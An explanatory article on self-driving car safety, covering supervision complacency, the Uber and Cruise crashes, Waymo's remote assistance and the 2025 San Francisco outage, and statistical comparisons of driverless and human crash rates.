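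Google encountered this problem in 2012, when it lent self-driving Lexuses to employees for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and they knew that a camera was recording them. Google later reported that one man had turned round to search the back seat for his laptop at 65 miles an hour. Other recordings showed people putting on make-up and napping. The company gave up on the supervised system and set out to build a car that needed no driver.

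Drivers of production cars relax too. IIHS lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for a month. By the end, drivers whose car also steered were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as they had been at the start. The sample was small, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road.

But watching the road isn't always enough. Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a nearly perfect system on a test track for half an hour, then put a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way. Twenty-one hit the object even though they were looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to respond. A camera that tracks a driver's gaze would not have detected anything wrong.

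### Tempe, March 2018

Test drivers are paid to supervise, but they face the same difficulty. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her.

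| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
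| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

When the radar first detected her, the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour and was about 110 metres away. It could have stopped in about 28 metres at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed the system. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

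The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when it began. By the time it ended, even the hardest permitted braking could not prevent a collision, so the software planned only to slow gently and sounded an alert. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 18 miles an hour instead of 39. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

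This design left the operator to handle the hardest situations. She was on her second lap of a fixed test route, and while the car was moving she looked down towards where she had put her phone 34 percent of the time. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before.

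The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and not doing enough to prevent complacency. Both findings are fair, but the second is more useful because any company can expect some operators to lose concentration on a route they have just driven, and Uber had removed the braking that could have made up for it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when it cannot avoid a collision.

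### Drivers who may look away

When a Level 3 system asks a driver who has been reading to take over, that driver needs time to understand the road again. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. They took from about 2 seconds to almost 26. The median was 4.6 seconds for people who had nothing else to do and 6.1 for those who had been reading. A car at that speed travels 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and about 800 in 26.

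In simulator tests at the Technical University of Munich, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with the shorter warning decided sooner but generally responded worse. An international regulation gives drivers 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself, so the system has to keep driving competently for at least that long after detecting a problem.

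Carmakers have mostly restricted Level 3 to slow traffic, where a car travels less far during the handover and other drivers expect cars to stop in the lane. Honda leased 100 such cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its version in Germany in 2022, at first for motorway traffic below 60 kilometres an hour, and later raised the limit to 95. BMW introduced its own system in 2024.

Few people bought these systems. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its own in 2025, and Mercedes reportedly left Level 3 out of its updated S-Class in early 2026 because of weak demand and high costs. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one limited to 50 kilometres an hour and the other to 80. In June 2026 only one company had a permit to offer Level 3 cars in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s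 April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Demand may grow as the speed limits rise. For now, Level 3 competes with cheaper driver assistance that works at full motorway speed and gives drivers much of the same comfort, although they still have to watch the road.

### From one project to thousands of taxis

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 with a safety driver in every car. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype that had no steering wheel or pedals. The project became Waymo in 2016. From April 2017 it gave rides to selected members of the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, and it began charging in December 2018, but nearly all of those cars still carried a safety driver. In October 2020, 11 years after the project started, Waymo opened a service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area with nobody but the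 passengers aboard.

Waymo's service grew slowly at first and then fast. By February 2026 it had 3,000 vehicles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported 14 cities in September. A month later, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reported a fleet of 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas.

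The fleet is unevenly spread. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, a record for the state, but that its cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

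Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly aims to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The 2026 target looks out of reach, since Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles.

Chinese companies operate on a similar scale. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, and by then its service had reached 22 cities, a few of them abroad. Pony.ai had 961 driverless taxis in November 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026.

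Tesla's service has grown more slowly and is harder to classify. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In March 2026 Tesla told a US senator that the service was "fully autonomous", but most of the cars still had a safety driver in the passenger seat that spring, according to techyes (2026). Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service started in 2025 with a person in the driver's seat. A ride with an employee aboard can show that the software drives well, but not that Tesla can run the service without the employee.

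### What happens when a car asks for help

Waymo's cars have nobody aboard to ask, so they contact remote staff. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey put questions about this to seven companies. Waymo's reply describes a request in roughly these steps:

1. The car's software meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a request. It remains in control and keeps trying to resolve the question itself.
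2. A dispatch system passes the request to a free agent with the right training for it.
3. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras and answers. The Autopian quotes Waymo's explanation that the questions are often multiple choice. The agent may also suggest a path round an obstacle.
4. The car checks the answer against what its sensors now detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one recorded case, the car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking the suggested path.
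5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

Waymo reports that its agents answer a car's request for help within seconds on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

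Companies set different limits on what remote staff may do. Aurora (2026) runs driverless trucks, and its remote staff cannot steer or brake them. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, it pulls off the road safely by itself. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

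*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises Waymo's use of staff abroad partly because signals take longer to reach them. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds to the staff abroad and 150 to the American centres. This difference matters little when staff give advice, though it would matter much more if they were driving. A car moving at 25 miles an hour travels about a metre in the extra tenth of a second, many of the cars asking for help have stopped, and the agent takes seconds to answer anyway.

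The senator's complaint about licences is stronger. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a local driving licence and trains them in local road rules, but it doesn't require them to have passed an American driving test. The companies also claim that their cars will reject dangerous advice. According to the senator's office, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, but when it cannot tell whether a bus is still loading children and asks an agent, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

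### When pulling over did the harm

If help does not arrive, a driverless car is supposed to bring itself to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only that the car has stopped in a way that should reduce the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody aboard. She entered its lane about 21.5 feet ahead, 0.78 seconds before impact. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the car was still speeding up slightly and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. Its front wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

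The software classified the impact as another vehicle hitting the car from the side. Pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible because it clears the lane, so the car set off towards the kerb about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but the software detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car, though it did not identify her body as the cause.

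Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was already pulling over. They had seen the woman on the bonnet in a short video of the collision, but nobody had asked them whether the car should move. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission. The car had been tracking a pedestrian moments earlier, and the woman's legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout.

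A car that waits in a dark lane may also cause another crash. But Cruise's car was on a street with a 25-mile-an-hour limit, where a few seconds' delay would have added little risk. After any impact that might have involved a person, a car should stay still until someone has checked underneath it. Waymo told the senator that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person confirms it. Pulling over is safe only if the software can reliably rule out a trapped person, which Cruise's software could not do.

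Cruise made the consequences worse for itself. In its early reports to some regulators, it said that the car had stopped after hitting her but not that the car had dragged her, according to Fortune (2024). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company never regained permission to run cars without a human driver in the state.

A fault in the driving software can also prevent a controlled stop. In October 2021, an otherwise harmless rounding discrepancy shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car in California. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly paper. A driverless car therefore needs a separate way to stop that works when its main software fails.

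### The night the signals went dark

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. American drivers treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's software did the same. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first, a precaution Waymo had added when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also that requests spiked and a backlog delayed the answers, which added to the congestion.

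A shared pool of agents works well when cars get into difficulty independently, because few of them ask for help at once. Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 140 a minute, and normal demand is 70 a minute. That leaves capacity for another 70 a minute. If 500 cars in one city ask at the same moment, the last one waits about seven minutes. A car waiting at a junction blocks it, and the cars behind may ask for help too.

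SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts more than 1,500 stalled taxis, which KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes as stuck for two minutes or more. That figure may count stops instead of separate cars, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) gives a local fleet of only about 1,000. If so, there was roughly one long stop for every five successful crossings.

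Although stopping was the cautious choice for each car, it caused problems for the city. At least three cars obstructed emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stalled taxis also got in the way of firefighters called to two separate fires, one of which had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

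The stalled cars also blocked each other. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff help each car separately. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked less like a software failure than an "operational management failure". He is mostly right, since the cars were programmed with a rule for dark signals and had applied it thousands of times. But the software also made the cars request confirmation, and nobody had adjusted that behavior for a fleet of that size.

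Waymo has since sent its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with less hesitation when the traffic lights are out. That removes many of the requests, which is better than hiring enough agents for the busiest night in ten years. It will not help in an earthquake that also blocks streets and brings down phone networks, because the cars would then need help with many different problems and might be unable to request it.

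### How much human help there is

Nobody outside the companies knows how often driverless cars need help, because all seven refused to tell the senator. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Some commentators infer it from staffing. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) argues that 70 agents could not cover 3,000 vehicles unless the system handled the vast majority of situations alone. It adds that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, a rule they have since loosened.

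The ratio rules out remote driving, because one person cannot drive 43 cars. It is much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles each hour for every agent on duty. An agent who spent 30 seconds on each request without a break could answer 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The cars probably request help far less often than that, since agents have breaks and other duties, but the staffing figure alone is not enough to confirm it.

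Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense". Waymo insists that these people only advise the car. Each is partly right. The car does all the steering and braking, and it decides whether to act on the advice. But choosing a path round an obstacle is a tactical decision, which SAE International counts as part of driving, and a person who suggests a path contributes to that decision.

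A car can receive remote help and still qualify as Level 4, which requires only that the car can reach a safe stop without a person. Most of the cars stranded in San Francisco arguably met that requirement. The level describes who is responsible for the fallback, so a company can truthfully claim Level 4 even if its service depends on people to keep the cars moving.

California's new rules will reveal some of this dependence. The state's DMV now requires companies to report immobilised vehicles, and it sets training and licensing standards for remote staff. But a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A taxi that blocks a junction for ten minutes, receives an answer and drives on does not count, so most of the long stops during the power cut would have gone unreported. If companies also had to report how long cars wait in traffic for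 an answer, and how often the answer changes what the cars do, the reports would cover those stops without revealing how the software works.

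## Rare events and the safety record

Reports of cars stalling or needing remote help show how dependable a driverless service is. Its safety is harder to measure, because serious crashes are so rare that a car can drive a long way before its record is good evidence of its crash risk.

A system that handled 99.99 percent of its miles without a serious error would do far better than RALPH, which steered 98.2 percent of its miles in 1995, but it would still make 100 serious errors per million miles. If one in ten of those errors injured someone, the system would have 10 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.8 per million miles on the streets where its taxis run, so the system would be more than twice as dangerous. Few passengers would suspect this, since someone taking five-mile trips would experience a serious error only about once in 2,000 rides.

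### How many miles it takes

Suppose deaths happen at random at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is exp(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, a true rate above 3/n would therefore have made that record less than a one-in-twenty event. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

95% upper bound on the rate = 3/n

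To show that it matches a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 3 / 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known version of this calculation. Their result, reported in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), is 275 million miles, which is higher because they used the 2013 rate of about 1.09.

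The required distance grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, which raises the distance to about 273 million miles. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99, or 303 million miles, but the rate is usually lower in the first quarter than for the full year.

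Even a good system can easily fail this test. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 22 percent chance of none. After one death, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs about 430 million miles to show that it matches the 2025 rate.

Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND calculated that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 deaths at the 2013 rate, and the safer cars about 44. Chance alone often moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so a difference of 11 is barely convincing. The paper argues that RAND and two companies with similar estimates were wrong to use a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small counts, and proposes a method for counts of zero to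 ten fatal crashes.

In 2016 even the smaller distance, 275 million miles, looked impractical, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover it. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, its fleet would cover that distance in about 16 months, but 5 billion miles would still take 24 years.

### The long tail

A long safety record is less reassuring if the next difficult situation is of a kind the cars have never encountered. Driving has many such situations, each rare but together common enough to matter. Nobody can list them in advance, but a method named after the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how often new kinds will occur.

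Suppose a company has logged 10,000 hard events and sorted them by kind, and 40 of them are the only example of their kind. If an engineer removes one event from the log and looks for another like it among the remaining 9,999, the search fails only for those 40. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is therefore about:

(kinds seen exactly once) / (all events) = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

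A fleet that has one hard event every 1,000 miles and drives 4 million miles a week has 4,000 hard events a week. If 0.4 percent of them are of a kind not yet in its log, that is about 16 events a week. This share can be estimated by dividing the number of kinds that appear only once in the log by the total number of events logged. More driving lowers the share, but often slowly. If the log grows from 10,000 events to 100,000 and 200 kinds appear only once, the estimated share is still 0.2 percent, so ten times as many events have only halved it.

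The estimate assumes that events are independent and that the mix of events does not change, but events in a taxi fleet often come in clusters. If five cars enter the same closed lane on one night, the log will contain five examples, making that kind of event look familiar even though it has happened on only one occasion. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the events. If a mattress and a sofa on the road count as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once. The estimate measures only frequency, so most of the new kinds could be harmless.

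A software update can change which events are hard for the car, so miles driven before the update are weaker evidence of how safe the new version is. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a fault at stopped school buses that would not have appeared in logs from the previous version. A new city changes the mix of events, so years of driving in Phoenix reveal little about how the car will handle snow in Denver.

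Insurers face a similar problem when a fleet they cover moves to new roads. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses credibility, a standard actuarial method that combines a fleet's own record with outside data and gives the record more weight as it grows. This seems a sensible way to treat safety claims too, because a record from one city is still evidence about safety in another, though weaker.

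### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so a fleet's injury rate becomes clear much sooner. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. The table gives the resulting counts, with intervals that reflect random variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human figures.

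| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

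The 95 percent figure, which the company and the press quote most, is based on three crashes. Two more crashes would have reduced it to 91 percent.

Most of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoid are at intersections, where they had 15 such crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. The smallest percentage reduction is in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of all their injury crashes. They had 88 of these instead of an expected 169.

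Waymo's researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In their first comparison, over 7.1 million miles, they found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. In a second, over 56.7 million miles, they found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent. The overall reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 80 percent while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

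### Studies by outsiders

The most useful independent check comes from IIHS. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, crashes that happened during manual driving or on private property, and events that were not really crashes, they had 736 left. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22 percent.

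Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (interval 60 to 75 percent), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (interval 68 to 89 percent).

The study also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into human-driven cars, though this difference could be due to chance. Some people suspect that cautious cars lead other drivers to hit them from behind. If hesitation does cause some of these crashes, it has not made them more common overall.

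The two analyses differ most on San Francisco. Waymo reports an injury rate there 90 percent below a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in the San Francisco area at 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure averages over a whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets its taxis use.

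Because the result depends so heavily on one adjustment, a stricter benchmark is a useful check. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities. The IIHS human rate for four of those areas is 1.49, which would make the reduction about 55 percent. This comparison is unfavorable to Waymo, whose total includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. The benchmark also determines how many injuries the cars are estimated to have prevented. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, but with the IIHS rate the number would be about 220.

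*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data and can include every company. Single-vehicle crashes and turns across another car's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. These results cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, but they are consistent with the rate studies on which mistakes the cars avoid.

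Insurance claims are another way to compare safety, and they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers generally. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the gap.

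### Criticisms and replies

Critics point out that Waymo chooses where it drives. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's figures also leave out freeways, where its mileage was still small, so they don't show how safe its cars are on the roads California barred them from in November. The cities in the comparison get little or no snow.

Within those limits, the choice of roads probably explains only part of the gap. Only 5 percent of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, so avoiding rain altogether could not produce a 68 percent reduction. Speed is a more serious concern, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human ones. This suggests its cars drove on slower streets, where crashes hurt people less. Nobody publishes mileage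 by speed limit, so researchers cannot correct for the difference.

Critics also object to the human benchmark, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept it as a baseline but caution that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a driverless service safe. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on existing traffic. It uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulations, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A city deciding whether to admit the taxis should compare them with the average driver, but a sober person deciding whether to drive home needs a comparison with attentive, unimpaired drivers.

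The injury figures for driverless cars look better partly because about half of those in these crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. In Jang's data, someone was injured in 66 percent of human crashes, 44 percent of those involving an occupied driverless car and 14 percent of those involving an empty one. He calculates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent, which is convincing evidence about the driving itself.

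Empty miles still add traffic. If taxis drive half their miles without a passenger, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles becomes about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger. That is still 64 percent below Waymo's human benchmark, but only slightly below the IIHS benchmark.

The company supplies the data and decides how to describe each crash. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way from the company's wording. Waymo points out that the law requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and it publishes a list that lets anyone match its totals to the federal reports. This makes a large hidden number of injury crashes unlikely. The serious-injury count is less certain. Waymo relies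 on police reports to confirm severity and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get one, and with only three confirmed crashes, one or two unknowns would matter.

Waymo agrees with its critics that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths, and does not report them separately. In IIHS data, human drivers on comparable roads were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. According to the California State Assembly, companies had reported two deaths to NHTSA since 2021. Even if both involved Waymo, human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 6 percent of the time, which is encouraging but just misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

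The totals also combine many versions of the software. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, the increase would probably be clear within a month or two. A doubling of serious crashes would take much longer to detect because they are so rare. Waymo has had one about every 90 million miles, so a version twice as dangerous would have about five in a year instead of two, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Waymo therefore has to judge each version before release, using simulation, tests and a written argument called a safety case, and can confirm that judgement from its crash record only long afterwards.

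### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car had braked from 17 miles an hour to about 6, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

Slowing that much takes about 3 metres and 0.6 seconds of hard braking. A driver who reacted half a second later would have travelled nearly 4 metres before braking and hit the child at the full 17 miles an hour. The car did well on this measure, and many people would have done worse.

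But stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If the car had approached at just under 16 miles an hour and braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child. Whether 17 was too fast depends on how many children were nearby and what was blocking the view. Careful drivers slow down near a school before they see anyone run out, so the car's speed before the child appeared matters at least as much as its reaction.

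This crash is one of about 183 injury crashes in the safety statistics, so it barely affects the rate. An investigation can uncover details that the rate doesn't show, such as whether the software treats a street outside a school differently from other streets with the same speed limit.

### Interventions and supervised miles

Before companies had enough crashes to compare, the press often ranked them by how far their test cars drove between "disengagements", in which the system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. California required companies to report these annually. The distance between disengagements was a poor measure because a company could increase it by testing on quiet roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. Services operating under a deployment permit did not have to file the reports.

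California dropped the requirement in April 2026. Companies must now report immobilised cars, mileage and system failures. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s. This measure is harder to manipulate than a driver's decision to intervene, and it should show some near misses.

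Tesla's published crash figures for its supervised system are not comparable with Waymo's. They cover cars with a driver who is supposed to correct the software's mistakes, so a low crash rate reflects both the driver and the software. Crashes that the driver prevents do not appear in the record. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so mostly on easy roads. But supervision can also raise the crash rate, because it makes people inattentive.

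Tesla does not publish the mileage of its driverless rides. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies do not, which makes their crash rates impossible to calculate. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence that other companies' driverless cars are safe.

### Fewer injuries and stranger failures

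Rivers compared Waymo's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes with its recall of all 4,488 cars for mistakes that most people rarely make. The claim can be true despite the recall, because people and driverless cars tend to fail in different situations. Human drivers understand a closed lane or a police officer's raised hand, but they look at phones, drink and misjudge gaps at intersections. These lapses happen in ordinary traffic, where people do most of their driving, and they cause many injuries. Software that monitors all directions continuously, without fatigue, avoids most of these lapses.

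An average over all miles can hide very bad performance in rare scenes. Suppose one mile in 10,000 contains a scene that the software handles badly, and that in those miles human drivers have 10 injury crashes per million miles while the driverless car has 1,000, or 100 times as many. Those crashes add only 0.1 per million miles to the car's overall rate. If the car has 0.57 injury crashes per million miles in all other miles, its overall rate is 0.67, which is the same as Waymo's and 82 percent below Waymo's human benchmark.

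Many of the strange failures don't appear in crash statistics. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds a crash-free mile to the record, and so does one that delays an ambulance, even if the delay harms the patient.

The mileage also overstates the fleet's experience with events that affect a whole city. Thousands of cars may drive through one power cut or flood, but they share the same software and may all make the same mistake, so the event is closer to one trial than to thousands. If a fleet has been through ten such emergencies without a death, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the chance of a death in the next one at about 30 percent, and another 100 million ordinary miles would not lower that bound.
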